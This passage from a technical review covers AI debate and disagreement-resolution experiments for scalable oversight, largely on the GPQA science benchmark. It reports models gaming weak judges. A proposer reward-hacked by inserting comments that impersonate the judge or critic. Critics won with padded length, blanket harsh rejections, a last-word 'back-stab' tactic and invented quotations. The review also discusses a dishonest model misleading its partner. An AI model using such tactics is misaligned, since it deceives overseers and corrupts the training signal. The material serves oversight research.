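GPQA has been public since 2023, so a judge model's training data may include the questions and answers. A judge that has memorized an answer can reach the correct verdict without the debate, so that verdict is not evidence that the arguments helped.

Khan and colleagues checked whether their model judges had memorised the dataset by giving them only the question and the two answers, without the story. The judges scored 48%, about the same as guessing, so they had probably not memorised it. The check is less conclusive on GPQA, because a judge with a high unaided score may have memorised the benchmark or may know chemistry.

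If the judge has memorised some of the answers, the measured gain from debate will usually be too small. For example, if the judge remembers 30% of the answers and debate adds ten percentage points on the other questions, the measured gain is only seven points. The absolute score is more misleading, since every answer the judge remembers raises it. Memorisation can also create a false gain, for example if the judge recalls an answer only after a debater repeats a phrase from the published explanation.

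An experimenter could test for memorisation by changing the numbers in a question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, or by adding unpublished questions of similar difficulty. Discarding every question that the judge answers correctly alone is riskier, because it can make useless debates appear to help. A judge that guesses between two options gets about half the questions wrong, and its baseline is 0% if only those questions are kept. If it guessed again after reading useless debates, it would score about 50%. To get a valid baseline, the judge has to answer the remaining questions again without a debate.

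### A checklist for reading a debate result

1. Look for the judge's unaided score on the same questions, with the same answer options and equally careful prompts.
2. If the only baseline is consultancy, find out who chose the consultant's answer.
3. Work out what a judge would score by always siding with the stronger model, the protagonist or the proposer.
4. Where models chose their own answers, find the judge's accuracy on the questions they got wrong, and the number of such questions.
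5. Compare the gain with its paired margin of error, counting questions and not verdicts.
6. Convert any PGR back into percentage points.
7. Check that the answer order was random and how the program handled unreadable verdicts.
8. Ask whether the judge could have seen the benchmark in training.

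## What happens when a weaker model judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of debate with weaker models as judges, and GPQA was one of its nine tasks. They used 128 questions from each task and cut each to two answer options. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debates had three rounds, and both debaters argued simultaneously in each. At each turn, a debater drafted four arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive.

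In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read the source text: QuALITY, BoolQ and GPQA-Extractive. Five tasks had no source text: GPQA, the MMLU exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last task combined images with college-level questions.

### GPQA with and without an expert's explanation

On the tasks with a source text, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering alone. All four judges were most accurate when they could read the text. In GPQA-Extractive, the text is an expert's explanation of the answer, so a judge who can read it would gain little from a debate over excerpts.

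When there was no source text, debate still beat consultancy, but it did much less well against direct question answering. The table gives the results for the five tasks together.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to two of the four judges. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most relevant to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. The benefit for GPT-3.5 is doubtful because, with four judges, the Holm correction would have required a p-value of 0.025 or less for that result.

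Only 128 of the 640 questions behind these comparisons came from GPQA, so the effect on GPQA alone could have been better or worse than the effect in the table. GPQA was also hard for debaters of that period, which often got the answers wrong. The 2024 results are therefore little evidence of how a weak judge would do on GPQA with debaters that can answer the questions.

Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit on easier questions that everyone could read. When GPT-4 debaters argued over MMLU questions, Claude 2 did no better as judge than when it answered alone. With GPT-4 in every role, debate scored below the best single-model prompting method on nine of ten benchmarks, all but TruthfulQA. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge's poor deliberation was the bottleneck, and suggested returning to GPQA with the next generation of models.

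### Training the judge

Developers usually train and select language models to answer questions directly, and the models may have had little training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this put debate at a disadvantage in their experiments, and suggested training models to judge debates.

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024) tests weaker judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in subjects including chemistry, mathematics, law and history. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option, and two copies of GPT-4o debated, one defending that option and the other the correct one. The researchers trained each judge on 500 debates and the correct answers. They also trained a second copy of each judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, so that extra practice on the subject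 could not explain any advantage of the first copy.

| Judge | No debate | Debate | Debate with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Debate added four to seven points on 1,000 test questions. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never did better than the trained copy that saw no debates, whichever model was debating. The benefit of debate also disappeared when the researchers mixed transcripts from weaker debaters into the training data, presumably because the judge learned to ignore the arguments.

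These questions are easier than GPQA's, at roughly high-school level, and only some are about science. The team had tried GPQA first, without training the judge, and debate did not help. They could not repeat the training on GPQA because their design used 1,500 questions for training and testing, and the largest version of GPQA has only 546.

### When the stronger model is wrong

The experiments so far assigned models the answers to argue for. In training, a model would more likely argue for the answer it prefers, and the judge would need to notice when that answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues examined this with open consultancy and open debate. The model preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

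In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When open debate added an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. On the tasks without a source text, Gemini Pro 1.5 was about equally accurate overall in both formats, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

Overall accuracy can fall even when judges catch many more errors, because right answers outnumber wrong ones. If the model is right 84% of the time, losing one point of accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of 5.25 points on its wrong answers (0.84/0.16). The break-even gain is only 1.5 points for a model that is right 60% of the time, but 24 points for one that is right 96% of the time, like the best models on GPQA Diamond.

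Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. Someone who only wants answers should usually trust a model that is right 96% of the time. The other 4% matters more when training the model, because approving those answers rewards its mistakes. Rejecting a right answer also does harm, but mostly by withholding a deserved reward.

### How judges went wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. They read none from GPQA. On the logic puzzles, nearly all the mistakes came from the judge's own faulty logic.

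The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. In six debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly. In two others, the dishonest debater drew the judge's attention to only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in another, the dispute could not be settled without outside information.

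GPQA debates could fail in several of these ways. A physics calculation resembles a logic puzzle, since everything the judge needs is on the page if it can follow the steps. A chemistry question that depends on practical know-how may be closer to the dispute that needed outside information. Ambiguity should be less common because specialists checked the questions.

Judges who did not know the subject sometimes still chose the right answer because they noticed evasion. In one consultancy, the consultant had to argue that a computer first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked which program had won and which player had lost. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, and then made a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge chose the other answer, 2016, and gave the evasion as its reason. Looking for evasion probably works less well against a debater that knows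 its field. In the fermion debate, Bob could answer any request for details with a precise, confident and false statement about the triplet state.

### When a critic helps

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tried to work out why proposer-critic debate helps some judges and not others. They used programming, puzzle and mathematics tasks, with no science questions. The judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in GPQA debates without an article.

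The table shows how many macro-F1 points debate gains over two baselines. In one, open consultancy, the proposer adds arguments for its solution. In the other, the judge sees only the solution.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over open consultancy | Gain over the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
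| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 17.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | −5.0 |

On puzzles and programming, debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

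The mathematics results look much weaker against the second baseline, in which the judge reads the solution alone. All three judges scored lower after a consultancy than under this baseline, because the proposer's extra arguments persuaded them to approve wrong solutions. Much of debate's apparent gain on mathematics therefore came from comparing it with consultancy, which had made the judges less accurate.

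Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions for debate to help, both of which must hold:

- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first condition concerns classifying solutions, not producing them. All the debater models were better at recognising a correct solution than at writing one. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. The same was true in the pairs where debate failed, so this difference cannot explain the failures. In those pairs, the judge was about as good a classifier as the critic. The critic led by 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models, and gpt-oss-120B was slightly behind its judge.

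To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts in full debates showed such signs. With Qwen3-4B, the figure was 53%, compared with 67% in consultancy. With gpt-oss-20B, it was 31%, compared with 82% in consultancy.

### Checking the critic or copying it

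Other figures from the same project make the second condition less convincing. In a later account, Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall, a measure of how many solutions they label correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that gained most on programming, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" and that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification.

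This is hard to reconcile with a judge that appears to check nearly everything. But the reported checking rates covered only correct verdicts, so they left out the debates in which the judge followed a mistaken critic. A judge may also check only superficially and still accept the critic's conclusion. The comparison of recall also has a weakness, because the questions that critics get wrong are probably harder for judges too.

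A judge that checks its critic's claims may be less accurate today than one that copies the critic, but it may also be harder to fool. This matters for oversight because copying offers no protection if the critic starts to mislead the judge.

Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, objected in a comment that the format was more like a complicated grader than an adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. He also worried that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because it makes judges approve less often. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial. They also calculated that random verdicts with the same approval rates would have produced a gap of only about one point between debate and consultancy on programming, where the larger Qwen models had gained 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about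 11 for each of the puzzle pairs.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish the two conditions, and Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A large difference in general ability could explain much of the gain on the puzzles. The judge and critic also always came from the same developer, so they may have shared blind spots.

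### Testing the conditions on science questions

A test on GPQA would need many wrong solutions, which the strongest models no longer produce. A weaker proposer that solved 60% of GPQA's 448 main questions would supply about 180. The experimenter could then give the same critic to several judges and also measure how accurately each judge classifies the solutions without the critic. If the first condition is right, the gain from the critic should shrink as the judge's own score approaches the critic's.

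To test the second condition separately, the experimenter could show judges two versions of a debate, one in which the critic identifies a real error in the proposer's mechanism and one in which it objects just as confidently to a correct step. A judge that checks the claims should respond differently to the two, while a judge that copies the critic will reject both solutions. Using critics and judges from different developers would show whether shared blind spots matter.

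With a leading model as critic, the first condition should be easy to meet on GPQA, since the critic nearly always knows the answer. The second is more doubtful. A judge can often check a critic's claim about a program by tracing the code with a specific input, but has no similar way to check a claim about the colour of a chemical intermediate. Debate could therefore score well on GPQA just because the judge trusts a knowledgeable critic, and only the judge's response to the false critiques would reveal this.

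### More persuasive debaters

For debate to remain useful as AI improves, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. Early studies tested this with stronger debater models or best-of-N sampling, without training any debaters.

Khan and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY, where the judge cannot read the story. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. Three different judges each gave more accurate verdicts when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. With the best debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 54% in consultancy. Best-of-N helped less when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them, because the two models rated different arguments as persuasive.

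The effect was much weaker on questions without a source text, including GPQA. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared five debaters on these questions and found that higher-rated debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Best-of-4 selection, which was meant to imitate training, seemed to make debaters more persuasive but did not make judges significantly more accurate. The researchers considered this a mildly negative sign for training.

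In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model to win debates against copies of itself on QuALITY. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, and debate was the only protocol in which a stronger debater improved it significantly. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explained that an AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was. For the new experiment, the researchers trained a calibrated judge, whose confidence matched how often it was right. The result still depends on a story the judge cannot see, so it may not extend to GPQA questions, which come without an article.

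### Training debaters on mathematics

Training on questions that the judge can read began to show results in 2026. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

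The judge did not change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model it judged started out solving slightly fewer but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% in the comparison run, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, accuracy rose and then fell as Alice learned to earn high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors (reward hacking). On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training to avoid that fall.

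Alice used crude methods, writing comments in her solution while posing as the judge or as Bob, who did not exist in these runs. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial. When a real critic took part, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

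Part of this stability may instead come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge over the same number of steps. A single-player run with the same slower training would show how much this matters.

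The experiments with the weakened judge, which had to reply briefly and without reasoning first, provide some evidence that the exchange itself helped. The judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also answer Bob's critique. With this rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the normal judge with a critic but no rebuttal. Both formats with a critic used two-player training, so the slower learning rate does not easily explain the difference between them.

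When arguing before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote his accusations in capitals, and Alice answered in the same style. The rebuttal apparently helped by turning the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

### Critics that learn to mislead

Even with the normal judge, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer in preliminary runs without a word limit, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge.

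Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a critic exploit its judge. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, and its final accuracy with this judge was between that of a version trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

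The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer format, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then declared the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The team called this a back-stab strategy. They blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. They suggested penalising critiques that the proposer could show to be baseless, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

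The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse. This can happen when the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and the proposer is right 80% of the time. Only 35% of the judge's verdicts are right (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95), but a correct solution is four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the reward still favors solving the problem.

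Judge accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well debate would work in training. A proposer can learn something useful even when a protocol produces poor verdicts, and a judge that is accurate at first may have weaknesses that debaters will learn to exploit during training. Studies that only prompt their debaters, including every GPQA study so far, measure judge accuracy only before training.

The two training projects differ in several ways that could explain their results. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, without the cap on reasoning that Wells and colleagues imposed. Wells and colleagues published curves from a single random seed and put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Both projects still found that critics learn to win by means other than good criticism.

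### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same problem without changing any model's weights. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then calculate which solutions would win if the proposer, the critic or both picked their best options, and how often those solutions were correct. The 28 problems involved programming, abstract puzzles and computer-checked mathematical proofs.

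On programming, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed enough. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

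This conflicts with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. They concluded that the two must train together. The results may differ because of how much the proposer can learn. Choosing the best of 20 solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally, but over a long training run the proposer can discover a trick that fools an unchanging critic on every problem and use it everywhere. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture learning across problems, and that a trained critic might prove useful under stronger pressure.

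Training a critic to be useful is also difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic, Bob, according to the correct answers. Bob learned fairly well to say whether Alice's solution was right, but improved only slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. The ability to convince the judge would probably matter more on science questions, since leading models can already answer most of them correctly.

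GPQA has at most 546 questions for both training and testing, so it could not easily support such a training experiment. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems, Alice's rewards rose faster in training, but her accuracy on new problems was worse. They found that learning to exploit a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, since the same trick may work on any question. A debater trained on GPQA would have many chances to learn how to exploit the judge, even though it would have little science to learn from.

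## Letting the debaters change their minds

A weak judge has the most trouble when two capable models keep contradicting each other. Disagreement resolution is a protocol in which the models try to settle the dispute themselves before the judge rules. Yuyang Jiang, Chacha Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* and compared it with debate on difficult science questions. They took the idea from mediation, in which a third party helps two sides reach agreement instead of choosing a winner.

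### The protocol step by step

1. Independent answers. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately, each with four or five steps of reasoning.
2. Selection. The experimenter keeps the question only if the answers differ and one of them is correct.
3. Comparison. Each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every conflict between the two, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says for each one whether its own argument is stronger, the other model's is, or neither.
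4. Decision. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other one. It then rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
5. Repetition. If the answers still differ, the models go through steps 3 and 4 again, for up to five turns in total.
6. Verdict. The judge reads both models' final answers and reasoning, then picks an answer.

The comparison is supposed to expose the crux, the single disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on. The term comes from Double Crux, a technique for resolving disagreements between people. But the models are prompted to list every conflict, with no mention of a crux, so a model can list several without identifying which one decides the answer.

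Both models receive the same prompt, which casts them as PhD-level experts and instructs them to state any correction they accept from the other. The prompt does not mention winning. The judge's prompt includes whether the models agree and advises the judge to rely on logical coherence instead of knowledge of the subject. If the models agree, the judge can confirm their answer or override it.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and pick the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. After reading each other's answers, the models swapped answers, so they still disagreed. On the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again and Claude kept it, having only then identified the missing 7.

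The models reached the right answer, but Claude had temporarily given up a complete solution for one that broke the rules. In a debate on the same puzzle, Claude had to keep defending 3/7. It pointed out the missing number in round four, and the judge chose its answer.

### Three endings

A discussion can end with both models agreeing on the truth, with both agreeing on an error, or with continued disagreement after five turns. The judge's accuracy is then approximately:

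accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × P(agreement on the truth) + (1 − d) × q × P(continued disagreement)

Here a is the chance that the judge rejects an answer both models accept, and d is the chance that it picks neither answer when they differ. If it picks one of the two, q is the chance that it picks the right one. When both models agree on a wrong answer, the case adds nothing to accuracy, except in the rare event that the judge rejects that answer and finds the right one.

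In debate, neither side may switch, so the models always end in disagreement and accuracy depends almost entirely on q. In disagreement resolution, q matters only when the models fail to agree, which happened in 12 of 619 discussions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Replacing a judge that guesses in those 12 cases with one that is always right would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

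### Results on GPQA

Jiang and colleagues collected 620 disagreements from two pairs of models. Of these, 227 were on questions from GPQA, and the rest were on questions from SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The debates and the double consultancies both ran for five turns. The table compares the judge's accuracy on GPQA with that of the stronger model in each pair.

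| Models | Judge | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% | 65.4% |

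Disagreement resolution scored highest in every row, and its lead over debate was statistically significant in all but the first. It averaged 62.1% across the three benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for double consultancy and 49.2% for debate, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers.

The choice of judge mattered much more in debate than in disagreement resolution. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the weaker Gemma-3-4B as judge lowered GPQA accuracy by 14 and 22 points in debate, but by only 2 and 3 points in disagreement resolution.

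Stronger judges reversed the result. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by their unaided accuracy on each benchmark. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. These differences are small. GPT-4 is weak by the standards of late 2026, so the advantage of disagreement resolution may disappear at a fairly low level of judging skill.

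### How little the judge does

GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its reported accuracies imply that about 229 of its verdicts were wrong. At most 14 of these could have come from cases where the models still disagreed or where it overrode their shared answer, so it must have accepted at least 215 wrong answers that both models agreed on.

Jiang and colleagues hoped that a weak judge would find a shared conclusion easier to verify than a dispute. But their judge provided almost no oversight, because it approved nearly everything, which suggests that it hardly verified the answers. The 62.1% mainly measures how often two models that start out disagreeing settle on the correct answer. A program that copied their shared answer would have scored about the same.

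The protocol also makes verification harder. By the time the models agree, both have rewritten their reasoning to support the same answer, so their final statements may omit the objection one of them began with. If they agreed on 2E₁ in the fermion problem, the judge might see two explanations based on the exclusion principle and nothing about the symmetry of the triplet state.

### Always backing the stronger model

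Always taking the stronger model's answer, without discussion or a judge, would have scored 64.6% on average across the three benchmarks, 2.5 points more than disagreement resolution.

On GPQA, disagreement resolution beat the stronger model by 6 to 12 points. On the other two benchmarks, it did worse than the stronger model in seven of the eight combinations of models and judge. The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude was initially right on 63.6% of those disagreements, but accuracy after the discussion was about 38%.

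When Jiang and colleagues balanced the samples so that always backing either model would score about 50%, disagreement resolution still scored between 66.0% and 76.5% on GPQA, compared with 43.1% to 61.8% for debate. The largest gain was from 43.1% to 75.0%, for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking with Gemma-3-4B as judge.

The 75% score on GPQA is the best evidence in favour of the protocol. The models could not have reached it just by deferring to the one that was usually right, so the correct argument must have tended to win. It did not on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o and Claude scored about 35% on the balanced samples, below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

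The models' moves help explain the difference between the pairs. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, which suggests it was easy to sway in either direction. Claude abandoned a correct answer slightly more often than it adopted one (24.9% of moves versus 21.2%). GLM-4.6 moved to a correct answer about twice as often as it moved away from one.

Telling the models to be more or less agreeable made little difference. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, the standard prompt led to 85 correct verdicts, and prompts that told one model to seek or resist agreement led to between 84 and 86. Experiments on opinion questions suggest why such instructions may have little effect. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models reported strong agreement in at least 70% of replies under friendly instructions and in fewer than 20% under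 hostile ones, but their final choice matched their initial one in more than 90% of comparisons.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues offer a proof that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. The researchers measure calibration error, β, as the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main argument has four steps:

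1. A model choosing between two answers picks the one it considers more likely, so its confidence in that answer is at least 1/2.
2. Whenever its answer is wrong, the squared difference is at least 1/4. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 4β.
3. The chance that at least one of the two models is wrong is at most 8β, so they agree on the truth with a probability of at least 1 − 8β.
4. The weakest possible judge is right half the time in a debate. Disagreement resolution is certain to beat that if 1 − 8β is greater than 1/2, which requires β to be below 0.0625.

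The lowest reported calibration error is 0.068, for GLM-4.6 when it switched from a wrong answer to the right one. When models kept or adopted a wrong answer, their calibration errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.55.

The experiment could not have met the condition anyway, because the researchers converted low, medium and high confidence to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have an error of (1 − 0.75)², or exactly 0.0625.

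The formal statement also mistakenly defines confidence as the model's belief in the correct answer, not in the answer it picks. A model that is always certain of a wrong answer then has a confidence of 0 and an outcome of 0 on every question, which gives it a perfect calibration score. The four steps above avoid this by using the model's confidence in its own answer, which is also what the experiment measured.

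The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a protocol that does not meet it may still work. But the theorem does not explain the gains on GPQA, which are an experimental result.

### When one participant is dishonest

The study assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues write that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable, but they did not test this.

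Disagreement resolution would probably be more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest model. In a debate, the honest model keeps objecting however persuasive its opponent is, so the judge sees the objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to persuade the other one, and both then present the false answer to a judge that almost never rejects a shared conclusion. A model that switches as readily as GPT-4o would offer little protection. An experimenter could test this on GPQA by secretly instructing one model to defend a wrong answer and counting how often the other adopts it.

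### Discussion without a judge

If the judge only confirms what the models have agreed on, the experimenter could leave it out, as most research called "multi-agent debate" does. Several models, often copies of one model, answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. A program then takes the most common final answer. The aim is to improve the group's answers, not to help a weaker judge supervise the models.

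*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system by Omar and colleagues in which three models criticise each other until they agree. It raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 46.9% to 68.2%. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from the criticism, because taking a majority vote over several independent answers also raises accuracy. A fair test would compare the discussion with a majority vote that uses about as much compute.

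Discussion has little or no benefit over voting on independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains from multi-agent debate across its benchmarks. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models on GPQA Diamond, with three copies of a model discussing each question for three rounds. The models averaged 49.1% alone, 54.3% after discussion and 54.9% with a vote over nine independent answers. The difference between discussion and voting was well within the margin of error.

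Discussion at first appeared to beat voting. It led by four points in a pilot with seven models, and by 3.2 points (not statistically significant) with all 23. Ferreira and colleagues then discovered that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of the intended 40,960. The limit cut off many independent answers mid-derivation. It affected the discussions less, because a model could reach a conclusion sooner by building on the others' answers. After the researchers fixed the limit, voting scores for those eight models rose by up to 34 points and discussion's lead disappeared.

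Two other studies report that discussion did slightly better than independent voting on GPQA. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a discussion among four copies of a model with a vote over 20 independent answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) tested a staged discussion that ends in a weighted vote, then replaced that last step with a simple majority vote of independent agents.

| Study | Models | Discussion | Majority vote |
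|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 small open models | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 35.6% |
| *HCP-MAD* | Several different models | 54.0% | 52.5% |

The percentages in the last row match 107 and 104 correct answers out of Diamond's 198, a difference of three questions. The percentages from Zhao and colleagues match a set of 346 questions, on which the leads are 11 and 13 questions.

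Results on other benchmarks are also mixed. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting matched discussion at equal token budgets on school mathematics and MMLU-Pro exam questions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that multi-agent methods kept improving with larger budgets after voting had leveled off, especially on harder tasks. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that discussion can lower accuracy in groups where stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

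The comparison between discussion and voting also depends on how their compute is matched. On their main tasks, Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers, but discussion used 3.4 times as many total tokens as voting because the models kept rereading each other's answers. On GPQA Diamond, discussion typically generated 0.6 times as many new tokens as voting because later rounds were short.

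### When discussion can beat a vote

A majority vote fails when only a minority of the models have the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call these cases recoverable headroom, and they break down the gain from discussion as follows:

gain over voting = minority answers recovered + new correct answers found − correct majorities lost

Suppose a vote is right on 50 of 100 questions, and at least one model has the right answer on 20 of the others. If discussion recovers 8 of those 20, finds one answer that no model had at first, and makes 5 of the original 50 wrong, the score rises from 50 to 54. If the models merely drift toward the most common answer, discussion recovers none of the 20.

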